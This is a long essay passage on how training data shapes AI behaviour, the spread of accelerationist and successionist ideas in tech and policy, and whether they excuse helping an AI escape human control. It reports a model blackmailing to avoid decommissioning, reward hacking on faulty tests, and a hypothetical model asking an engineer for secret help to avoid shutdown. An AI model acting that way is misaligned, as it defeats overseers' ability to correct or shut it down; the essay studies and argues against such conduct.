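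This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A direct test would require training a model of Claude's size without the science fiction, and Anthropic does not report one. A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article offered another explanation, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is Omohundro's argument. One of the blackmailing models reasoned this way, noting that it could not serve its goal after being decommissioned. But it may have learned that reasoning from people who wrote about Omohundro's argument, so the transcript fits both explanations.

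Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement by training on ordinary conversations. On average across three tests, including the blackmail one, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the assistant gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. If pretraining did give Claude bad expectations about AIs, a modest amount of the right post-training overrode them in these tests.

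### Which characters a model takes after

Stories that don't mention AI can still change how an AI assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking one another for advice. In 100 of them, the person giving advice started slipping in harmful suggestions after being insulted. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

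Models can also pick up attitudes that no character states. In another experiment, some characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. A model trained on those stories chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

The assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, it tended to start mentioning bees. This suggests that a story about a courteous assistant who quietly betrays its employer might do more harm than one about an army of killer robots, though the researchers did not test AI characters. They also trained a finished assistant to write the stories and gave it no further training afterwards, so the effect may be weaker for novels included early in pretraining.

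Descriptions of people also affect how AI behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote matching sets of documents about 1,625 everyday uses of AI, changing only what the users usually wanted. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set. The copy trained on documents about users exploiting others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more than 2%.

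The distrust also affected how the models behaved in games. In one, a model starts with $10 and can send some to a partner, who receives triple that amount and may send some back. After seeing that a person had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the distrustful copy sent that person 8 cents on average, while a copy that had read about users helping others sent about $4.30. When a random device had the same record, the distrustful copy sent it $7.19, so its distrust was specific to people. In a simulation where groups of five models shared a limited resource, one distrustful copy per group led all 15 groups to exhaust it within a year.

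Kumar and colleagues found that the model's beliefs changed even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens. They also tried Tice's texts about misaligned AI, which produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour. A model's expectations about people therefore seem at least partly separate from its expectations about machines. Most results held in a second model, but some did not, including the size of the gap between people and devices.

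### Documents that change what a model says

Some documents change a model's stated opinions without having the intended effect on its behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, perhaps because they come to act like an AI that breaks rules. Telling a model during training that exploiting flaws is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same protection in advance, using about 56,000 documents that said reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws.

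The 70-billion-parameter model seemed to accept this. It praised reward hacking and kept to its view when challenged. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents made its misalignment worse, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable kept their scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

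Documents did steer the model when they linked reward hacking to ethical opinions it had not previously associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but don't reliably break old ones, at least at the scale they tested.

Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for fictional trading voyages. One model of about 110 billion parameters first trained on 190 million tokens about following a charter of fair principles, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the fair and most profitable choices later differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter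 in conversation just as often.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, in which a model was trained on about 3,000 documents meant to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77% on the paper's test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The Anthropic results look more durable, but in that work the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. The documents a model is trained on seem to matter most where later training supports them or does not address the situation.

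### Accelerationist texts

Nobody appears to have trained a model on Land's essays or the e/acc manifestos and measured the effect, so the existing experiments give only rough guidance. The two Tice models with added texts were each trained on over five billion tokens of synthetic documents, equivalent to more than 18,000 books of 200,000 words (about 270,000 tokens) each. Land has written only a few books, and his essays are dense, allusive and seldom show an AI assistant deciding what to do.

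A small number of texts can affect a model's behavior when used late in training, as the 100 sabotage stories did. But a company would have to choose to use accelerationist texts at that stage.

*Shallow Beliefs* may be the closest comparison, because accelerationists also present something most people consider bad as acceptable or good. A model trained on their writing might praise machine supremacy when asked but otherwise behave no differently, or it might behave worse in ways nobody intended. *Social Priors* raises another possibility. Land describes people as a drag on capital and their defences as an obstacle, and a model might learn contempt for humans from this more readily than it learns a theory of capital. Researchers could train one copy of a model on accelerationist essays, another on versions rewritten to defend human control, and a third on unrelated philosophy of the same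 length, then test whether each copy would help another AI get around its overseers.

### Whether to filter out warnings

The people who write most about AI deceiving or overpowering humans are often trying to prevent it. If their warnings teach models to misbehave, companies could remove the warnings from training data, label them as examples of bad behaviour, or add examples of good behaviour.

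AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues against the worry that stories about misaligned AI will make AI misaligned. Critics had accused the group of encouraging an AI takeover by writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one could happen. The group replies that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which invented documents about Claude cheating made Claude cheat more, but post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. It adds that one more story makes little difference among everything else in a model's training data.

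The later experiments mostly support this, with one important exception. Claude's blackmail seems to have happened in a situation that its post-training did not cover. Developers cannot foresee every situation, especially for AI agents that work alone for long periods, so what a model learned in pretraining may matter most when no one is supervising it.

Adding alignment texts looks like a better way to address this than filtering. The rate of misaligned answers was 45% in Tice's unaltered models, 31% with filtering alone, 9% with alignment texts alone, and 4% with both. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their alignment documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had learned almost nothing about such choices. A model that had never read about AI deception would also be poor at helping people detect it.

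There is a stronger case for filtering out details of how researchers monitor and test AI systems. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that an AI without this information would have to work out for itself how to get around security measures, and might make mistakes that give it away. Tice and colleagues also see a use for this kind of filtering. Leaving out technical details about monitoring would make little difference to most users, and models could still learn what deception is and why it is wrong.

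Broader filters carry a political risk. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment techniques, simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from a model's training data, and filters that use AI can remove whole viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset also affects the models other companies train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. A filter against texts that welcome machine supremacy would probably also remove criticism of them, since both discuss the same ideas in similar words. Companies that filter should at least publish what they remove.

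None of this gives writers much reason to keep quiet, because companies can leave a warning out of a model's training data while people go on reading it. AI Futures Project argues that if the danger proves serious, companies should clean their training data, since nobody could get everyone to stop discussing AI. It compares relying on silence to being locked in a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything people have ever written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley.

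## How these ideas reached the technology industry

Some of the people who fund and build AI have plainly read Land, but how far he or Yarvin influenced them is harder to establish. An investor who names Land as a source has at least heard of his ideas and wants to be associated with them. A shared investor or a party invitation shows that two people had contact, but one may not have persuaded the other. Similar opinions are the weakest evidence, because both people may have got them from Hayek or a science fiction novel.

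### Blogs, forums and cryptocurrency

Yarvin found some of his first readers among people who worried about AI. From 2007 he commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was writing the essays that led to LessWrong. In 2010 he debated the blog's other main author, the economist Robin Hanson, about Hanson's proposal to let betting markets choose government policies. Anissimov, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, became a neoreactionary, but few others did. In LessWrong's surveys of the early 2010s, only a few per cent of users called themselves reactionaries. Yudkowsky disowned the movement, and Alexander wrote the best-known rebuttal of it.

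Land was less well known than Yarvin in the technology industry. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* criticizes most accounts of neoreaction for concentrating on Yarvin and overlooking Land, whom it describes as more interesting. The encyclopedia article *Dark Enlightenment* says neoreactionaries had moved from blogs to forums by mid-2017.

Yarvin also had a more direct, financial connection to the industry. He spent years designing Urbit, a network of personal servers that its users would own, and in 2013 he co-founded a company, Tlon, to build it. Tlon's early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Their investment shows that they took Yarvin seriously as a programmer, but not that they shared his politics, since venture capitalists fund many founders they disagree with politically.

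According to lystn.fm's introduction to the interview *Ideology, Intelligence, and Capital with Nick Land*, Land was then writing a book about the philosophical implications of Bitcoin. Bitcoin runs without a central bank, which suits his theory of markets, but he did not inspire it. Programmers had been trying to make digital cash since the 1980s, and many of them had read the same Austrian economists as Land.

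### The rise of effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon and the user known as bayeslord met on Twitter Spaces, a live audio service. In a transcript on diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that they talked about the meaning of life and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. In May 2022, they and two other pseudonymous users published a newsletter about their new philosophy, e/acc. Verdon announced it on Twitter under the name Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied asking what e/acc was.

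The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a play on "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Many effective altruists had concluded that AI could kill everyone, and funded research and lobbying to prevent that. Their reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of their largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. ChatGPT appeared the same month, and e/acc offered the many people excited about it a cheerful alternative to warnings of doom.

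Effective altruists complained that e/acc treats whatever the universe does as good. One of them writes in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on their forum, that accelerationists answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. The writer finds this oddly defeatist for a movement that presents itself as brave. A commenter on LessWrong's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. Verdon had said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thinks the real disagreement between the two sides is about whether markets will make AI behave well.

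Accelerationists expect competing AIs to keep one another in check, and they fear that regulation would leave a few companies or a government in control of all the AIs. That fear is reasonable, but competing AIs might check one another without protecting people, just as two rival armies don't protect the farmers whose land they fight over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a compromise in November 2023. He wanted to accelerate technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with the rest.

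That same month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Accelerationists called it a coup by people who wanted to slow AI down, and celebrated when Altman returned five days later. The board had said only that he was not "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and many were about to sell shares at a high price, so his return does not show that they had adopted e/acc.

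In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, partly by having experts compare recordings of their voices. Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, reports that by then Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had called Jezos "brother", and Elon Musk had praised his memes. Baker-White describes Altman's exchanges with Jezos as joking, though journalists often cite Altman's post "You cannot out-accelerate me" as a sign of the movement's reach. Adding "e/acc" to a profile required no commitment, and many people later removed it.

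Verdon's own debt to Land is clearer. A few days after Forbes named him, his chip company, Extropic, announced $14.1 million in funding under the headline "Extropic assembles itself from the future". Land had written in *Machinic Desire* that the artificial intelligence invading from the future must "assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", meaning humanity's. Extropic's headline does not mention an enemy.

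### What Andreessen's manifesto kept and dropped

Marc Andreessen made his fortune with Netscape, an early web browser, and then co-founded one of the largest venture capital firms. On 16 October 2023 he published an essay called the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, it ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" that includes Land, Jezos and bayeslord. The list also includes Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand, so being on it is weak evidence of influence.

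Andreessen gives Land more credit in the main text, where he writes that combining technology and markets produces "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* quotes the sentence. This open acknowledgement is the best evidence of a link between Land and a major investor in AI. But Andreessen credits Land only with a phrase and a picture of how growth works, and the conclusion he draws from them is the opposite of Land's.

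| | Land | Andreessen's manifesto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markets | An intelligence that nobody oversees | "A form of intelligence" that finds out what people want |
| Positive feedback between markets and technology | Ends with machines that no longer need people | An "upward spiral" that makes people richer |
| Who is in control | Technocapital | People, who will always be "the masters of technology" |
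| Humans in the future | Superseded | 50 billion of them or more, some on other planets |

A critic quoted in Observational Epidemiology (2023) says that the manifesto "gets Land exactly backwards", because in Land's theory technocapital is in charge. Mattie Colquhoun, who writes Xenogothic, and the hosts of Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism* also argue that Andreessen misunderstood the manifesto's influences. Andreessen may instead have understood Land and disagreed with him. Either way, someone who knew Land only from the manifesto would not learn that he expects humans to be superseded.

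Andreessen thinks people will prosper because human wants are infinite, so there will always be more work to do. This has been true so far, but people may not be the ones who do the work. If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more for it, however many such jobs there are. People could still live well if they owned the machines or received a share of what the machines produced. But in the manifesto Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into zoo animals for the state to farm. His argument therefore requires either that machines remain unable to do some kinds of work or that ownership become much more widely spread, and he does not show that either will happen. Land's theory avoids this problem because he does not promise that people will prosper.

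The manifesto's politics are also more ordinary than Land's. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) treats it as a statement of effective accelerationism. In the manifesto, Andreessen praises free markets, says that delaying AI causes deaths, and lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among his enemies' ideas. He invests in AI companies, so he had reasons to say all this whether or not he had read Land.

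However, Andreessen's interest in Land appears real. He has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (Kritik Bakis, 2026), a repost of a New Yorker report. In October 2025, his firm devoted part of a podcast episode to Land, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). The guest who discussed Land was the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency fund, and the rest of the episode was about home batteries and the electricity grid.

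### Thiel, Vance and Yarvin

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has known Yarvin for many years. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin claimed he had been "coaching" Thiel and had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house. Yarvin had reason to exaggerate, but other people have seen the two together. A New Yorker reporter was at a veterans' lodge in Los Angeles in February 2020 when Thiel came in through the back door to hear Yarvin's first public talk in four years.

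Thiel had lost faith in democracy before Land wrote about neoreaction, and Land borrowed from him on this point. In a 2009 essay, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible", and Land discussed the online debate that included the essay near the start of *The Dark Enlightenment*. Thiel rejected Yarvin's remedy when Barton Gellman of The Atlantic asked him about it in 2023. He said it would not work and would produce something like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia, and he doubted that it would even speed up science and technology.

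In recent lectures Thiel has warned that fear of dangerous technology could lead to an authoritarian world government, which he identifies with the Antichrist. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* notes the similarity to Land's Human Security System. But Thiel's religious ideas come largely from the French thinker René Girard, who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there. Land told Compact that he found Thiel's view of history too secular.

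J. D. Vance, now the American vice-president, mentioned Yarvin by name in a 2021 podcast while discussing how conservatives could take back American institutions. He advised Donald Trump, if re-elected, to fire "every civil servant in the administrative state" and to defy the courts if they tried to stop him. Yarvin had proposed in 2012 that a new leader should "retire all government employees". Thiel may have brought the two men together, since Vance once worked for one of his investment firms and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

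The case that Yarvin influenced Vance is therefore good, but it concerns the civil service, and Yarvin was not the only source of ideas on that subject. In October 2020, before the podcast, the first Trump administration had created Schedule F, a job category that would have made many thousands of officials easier to dismiss. Firing civil servants would put machines in charge only if machines took over their work, which Vance did not propose.

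### Network states

A network state begins as an online community, buys land in several places and eventually asks other countries to recognise it. Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set out the plan in a 2022 book. In an interview with Long Lead, the journalist Gil Durán describes the idea as running a country like a corporation and names Thiel and Andreessen among its supporters.

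Srinivasan's proposed communities resemble Yarvin's sovereign companies, but both ideas have an older source among libertarians. In 2008, Patri Friedman co-founded an institute, with money from Thiel, to build settlements at sea, and in 2012 Land quoted Friedman on free exit. Srinivasan based a 2013 talk on the same book by Albert Hirschman from which neoreactionaries took the words "exit" and "voice". His communities would each have a founder with a good deal of power, like Yarvin's chief executive, but people would choose to join them, whereas Yarvin would turn existing countries into companies that already include everyone living there.

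The best-known project, Próspera, shows how much such places depend on ordinary states. It is a zone with its own business rules on the Honduran island of Roatán, and it has received money from a fund that Friedman runs and Thiel backs. Honduras created the legal basis for such zones in 2013, but a new government repealed it in 2022. In response, the company behind Próspera claimed nearly $11 billion in damages under a treaty between states.

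In March 2025 Wired reported that groups seeking lightly regulated "Freedom Cities" in the United States said they were meeting Trump's officials, according to China Heritage's *Contra Trump*. Such meetings show that the groups had access to the government, but lobbyists often meet officials without getting what they want. Supporting a network state also doesn't commit anyone to machine supremacy, because its members could choose to forbid AI.

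### Land's return to public attention

Land's blog had disappeared from the internet by 2022. In 2024 Passage Publishing, a right-wing American press that also publishes Yarvin, released a selection from it as *Xenosystems*. In January 2025 Passage held a ball in Washington for Trump's inauguration, and Yarvin attended. Land was becoming a familiar name on the American right, and Blaze Media's quarterly magazine ran a profile, *Nick Land*, that introduced him to readers who had never heard of accelerationism.

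Land reached a much larger audience in October 2025, when the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that its engineers were building demons. When Compact interviewed Land a week or so later, he said he had "no idea" how far his influence went and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also rejected the assumption that he had given engineers the idea, because in his theory it comes from the future and uses both him and them. If that theory were true, it would be pointless to ask who influenced whom, but the record of books, podcasts and investments can be explained without it.

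Land gave an interview to The Spectator the same month. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he says that people cannot control the process and that the only agency left to them is "alignment", by which he means cooperating with it. AI researchers use the same word for getting machines to do what people intend. Land was less sure about politics, telling Compact that Trump's return had sent him "back to the drawing board" and that he could not claim to have foreseen it.

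In February 2026 Richard Craib, founder of a hedge fund that trades using AI, flew Land to San Francisco. David Holz, founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted a party for him at a mansion. About a hundred people came, and several said they worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. Land met Yarvin there for the first time, and both reporters present thought the conversation went badly. Yarvin rambled and Land gave short answers. When Yarvin suggested that people without jobs might sell their organs, Land replied that robots would not need any. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, Land still wanted the world "shattered into a patchwork of microstates" but did not think anyone expected this soon.

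The party shows that Land now has personal ties to people in the industry, but it is weak evidence of what they believe. The New Yorker's reporter found the younger guests admiring and rather lost, and their questions did not sound especially right-wing. Someone asked Land what the point of having children was. The musician Grimes told him she felt an urge to make AI stop, and he predicted AI would persuade her to find its conquest of the universe beautiful. People who wanted machines to replace them would have had less reason to ask such questions.

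### How much influence on AI policy

d'Ancona writes that the people building the future "are listening to Nick Land", and jokes that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a worn copy of *Fanged Noumena*. VICE says that Land's ideas have started to influence the policies of the most powerful people on Earth. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, makes a narrower claim, that Yarvin has influenced powerful figures in the Trump administration. Vance's podcast supports Rosenberg, but d'Ancona and VICE do not identify a policy that would have been different without Land.

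Sceptics object to different parts of this story. Vance has named a thinker who influenced him, so Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* goes too far in mocking the idea that any thinker is an intellectual influence on America's present leaders. Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, criticises a German bestseller about AI and fascism for lumping neoreaction together with the libertarianism of the early internet, and argues that this does not explain why technology executives have moved to the right.

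In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, the philosopher Alberto Toscano (2026) warns that it is "tempting to over-emphasise" what the technology right says, even though he believes that a kind of fascism is taking shape around the largest technology companies. He pays more attention to what these companies build, such as Palantir's software for police, soldiers and immigration officers, and points out that many of the far right's present tools date from earlier governments. He also treats much of the talk as advertising, and notes that Palantir's chief executive began describing himself as a progressive after the Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections.

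In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. If accelerationist philosophy shapes AI policy, its influence is likely to appear in this decision, because the order was the kind of restraint on AI development that Land and Andreessen both oppose.

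The Republicans had objected in their July 2024 platform that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump cancelled it in a single order that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to the climate. In a second order three days later, he said that the United States should lead in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Superseding humanity would defeat the first aim and make the other two pointless.

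Politicians seldom announce an unpopular motive, so the people involved and the policy's contents also matter. The second order asked for a plan from a group that included Michael Kratsios, who had been Thiel's chief of staff, and David Sacks, who had written a book with Thiel. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was also advising the White House on AI. So people close to Yarvin's and Land's best-known admirers helped make AI policy. But in the plan they published in July 2025, they recommended research into interpreting and controlling AI systems and promised that AI would help American workers, both of which Land would count as part of the Human Security System.

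Other motives are enough to explain Trump's decision to revoke the order. Republicans usually oppose new regulation, AI companies and their investors wanted less of it, and both parties feared that China would overtake the United States. When Andreessen explained in July 2024 why he was supporting Trump, he complained about Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency and about a proposed tax on gains that investors had not yet cashed in. Trump would very probably have revoked the order even if Land had never written anything, but it is less certain that he would have done so without the money and lobbying of investors like Andreessen.

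Land could still have an indirect effect by making AI's takeover seem inevitable. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that public debate now treats it as settled that AI will transform everything and people can only adapt. Officials who believe this may not try to steer AI. But the belief has many sources, and some of the most important were people who were trying to prevent a disaster. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. No founder of a leading AI company has said anything comparable about Land.

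Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, note that Musk, Altman, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have all said they like the novels of Iain M. Banks. Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in the books. In Banks's Culture, vastly superior machines called Minds make nearly all the important decisions, and humans live for centuries without having to work. Banks, a socialist, imagined machine supremacy with the abundance that Andreessen promises, but without money or private companies.

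## Whether these philosophies excuse helping AI against human control

Reading Land or attending a party for him harms nobody, but his ideas and those of the successionists would matter far more if they led someone to help an AI escape human control. Suppose a model tells an engineer at an AI company that the company will shut it down in the morning, and asks her to help it avoid this and tell nobody. She has the access to do it, and she has read most of the writers who welcome machine supremacy.

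Someone who helps an AI against human control could get four things from these philosophies. The first is a motive, a reason that moves her to act. The second is a justification, an argument that helping is right or at least permissible. The third is an excuse, which admits that helping was wrong but denies that she deserves all the blame. The philosopher J. L. Austin explained the difference between justifications and excuses in 1956. Someone who breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, while a sleepwalker who breaks one has an excuse. The fourth is company, other people who share her beliefs and whose approval makes it easier to act on them.

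An engineer might help an AI model against human control because she is fond of it, and later find an argument in Nick Land's work that she was right to. She would then be using his philosophy to justify something she would have done without it.

### What the engineer would conclude from each doctrine

If she accepted Land's theory that capital is an artificial intelligence, she would have little reason to save this particular model, because the theory holds that competition improves machines partly by discarding the worse ones, and the company may want to free its chips for something better. The theory is more useful to her as an excuse. Land calls even the very rich servo-mechanisms, so she could say that she was only a part carrying out a signal. But a colleague who switched the model off or a judge who sent her to prison could say the same.

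Land's will-to-think, the drive of an intelligence to increase itself, has different implications for an engineer who could save a model from shutdown, depending on why her company is shutting it down. If a more intelligent model is replacing it, the will-to-think implies that she should let the shutdown go ahead. If the company thinks the model is too intelligent to be safe, she has a justification for saving it, probably the clearest one in Land's work. However, Land's example is Gandhi deciding whether to take a pill that would make him more intelligent but might change his values, and the engineer would be making that kind of decision for everyone else without asking them.

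Unconditional accelerationists would leave the decision to help an AI against human control to the individual. Their anti-praxis rejects collective attempts to steer history, and Garton told individuals to do as they like. Someone could treat this as permission to help. But the argument is about whether people can steer a whole civilisation for long. A person deciding what happens to one model plainly has some control, so they can't excuse their choice by saying that nobody does.

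A believer in exit might think that the model has as much right to leave as a dissatisfied citizen. Yarvin's own scheme counts against this, since he wanted cryptographic locks on weapons so that nobody could turn them against the company's owners. Exit also works best when it leaves other people free to stay or go. A family that emigrates doesn't take the country away from its neighbours, but people who lose control of a powerful AI may have nowhere to go. The doctrine applies better to the engineer, who can leave her job if she objects to the shutdown.

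Sutton, who sees AI as the next step in the universe's development, comes closest to discussing her case. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which he compares AIs with children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

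Shutting down a model differs from killing a child because a company that keeps the model's files can start it again. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Parents also restrain a child who is about to hurt someone, and a company may have no gentler way to restrain a model than to shut it down. Natural selection eliminates things as well as preserving them, so an admirer of evolution could describe either rescuing a model or shutting it down as evolution's next step.

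The idea of a worthy successor could give an engineer a stronger justification for helping AI against human control. A 2025 Wired report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, covers an earlier symposium of Faggella's whose stated aim was an intelligence so wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it determine the future of life. Samuel writes in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of her Vox article, that successionists think it is wrong "to keep the machines down", or even to align them with human values. An engineer who believed this might compare herself with the Americans who hid fugitive slaves in the 1850s.

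Americans who helped people escape slavery were not wrong to break the law in secret. But they knew that the fugitives were human beings who suffered and wanted to live as other people did. An engineer who helps an AI model escape human control doesn't know whether the model feels anything or what it would do once free.

A model's request for secret help doesn't show the engineer that it is worthy, since an unworthy model would ask too, and the request may even be evidence against it. Suppose that one model in ten is worthy, and that worthy models ask for secret help only one time in twenty because they usually prefer to argue their case openly, while unworthy models ask half the time. Only about one in ninety of the models that ask would then be worthy. These figures are invented, but a request should make the engineer more suspicious as long as worthy models are less likely than unworthy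 ones to ask for secret help.

### The argument from inevitability

The engineer might tell herself that machines will take over whatever she does. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man who builds AI at a big company and expects a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently powerless humanity. He told Teslo that this was not his "preferred outcome", but that nobody could stop superintelligence now. He didn't say the outcome would be good, so he offered an excuse for his work but not a justification.

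The usual reply to an engineer who excuses her help by saying that machine supremacy is certain is the dilemma that Land faced. Either her help is pointless, or the outcome isn't certain. An accelerationist could answer as the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered critics who argued that a sick man fated to recover has no need to call a doctor. Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover by calling one. In the same way, machine supremacy might be certain because enough engineers are certain to help. This answer is consistent, and it shows that help can matter even if the outcome is certain. But the forecast is now partly about what engineers will decide, so the engineer can't use it to make her decision, just as a juror can't decide how to vote by predicting the verdict.

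An outcome can look inevitable to each person involved and still depend on what all of them do. Suppose ten engineers are each asked to help an AI against human control, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will help is 65%, so each might think that refusing is futile. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, that chance drops to about 10%. The company can also improve the odds by ensuring that the AI would need two helpers instead of one, which lowers the 65% to 26%.

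Some people who consider the outcome certain still want to hasten it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, as writing that people can only choose "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Timing can matter a great deal, since a cure that arrives a year sooner saves a year's worth of patients, but hurrying could also change which machines take over. If Taylor is right that a machine's first goals may influence its later ones, researchers need time to find out what those goals are, and an engineer who rescues a model from a shutdown leaves them less. Even if she is certain that some machine will take over, she may still have good reason to care which one does.

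She might also just want to be on the winning side. In the summer of 1940 many French officials thought Germany had won the war. That forecast was reasonable at the time, but it was wrong, and although it helps explain why some of them collaborated, it does not justify their doing so. The engineer also has little reason to expect a reward. A machine that cared nothing for people would have no use for her once it was free, and one that did care would not mistreat those who had refused to help it. Land's comparison of humans with clay gives helpers no reason to expect a reward either, since the organic molecules did nothing for the crystals they replaced.

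Technology leaders have their own reasons to call superintelligence inevitable. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticises them for telling the public that it is coming anyway and that only they can make it safe. These two claims are in tension, because anyone who can make superintelligence safe must have some influence over how it arrives, and could use that influence to delay it.

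### Why people who build AI might find the belief comforting

Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in 2025. Memetics studies how ideas spread between minds and compete for space in them. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he focuses mostly on why it would spread.

Kulveit starts with people who know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. Nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good, so these people feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Kulveit also points to the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction, the wish to be on the right side of history, and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. People keep recombining old ideas, such as human cruelty, the widening circle of moral concern, and AIs as children,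 and the combinations that relieve the discomfort spread. Successionism relieves it well because in it the builder is a hero and the future is good. Kulveit says it provides "moral cover". If he is right, people first want to build AI and then adopt successionism to justify it.

Kulveit grants that builders have other ways to feel better, such as telling themselves that the risk is small or that responsible people should build AI before anyone else does. He considers successionism a less common result. The theory is hard to test because almost anything a builder believes could relieve some kind of discomfort. But researchers could check Kulveit's prediction that the tension grows as human-level AI gets closer and is strongest among people with close social ties to those developing it.

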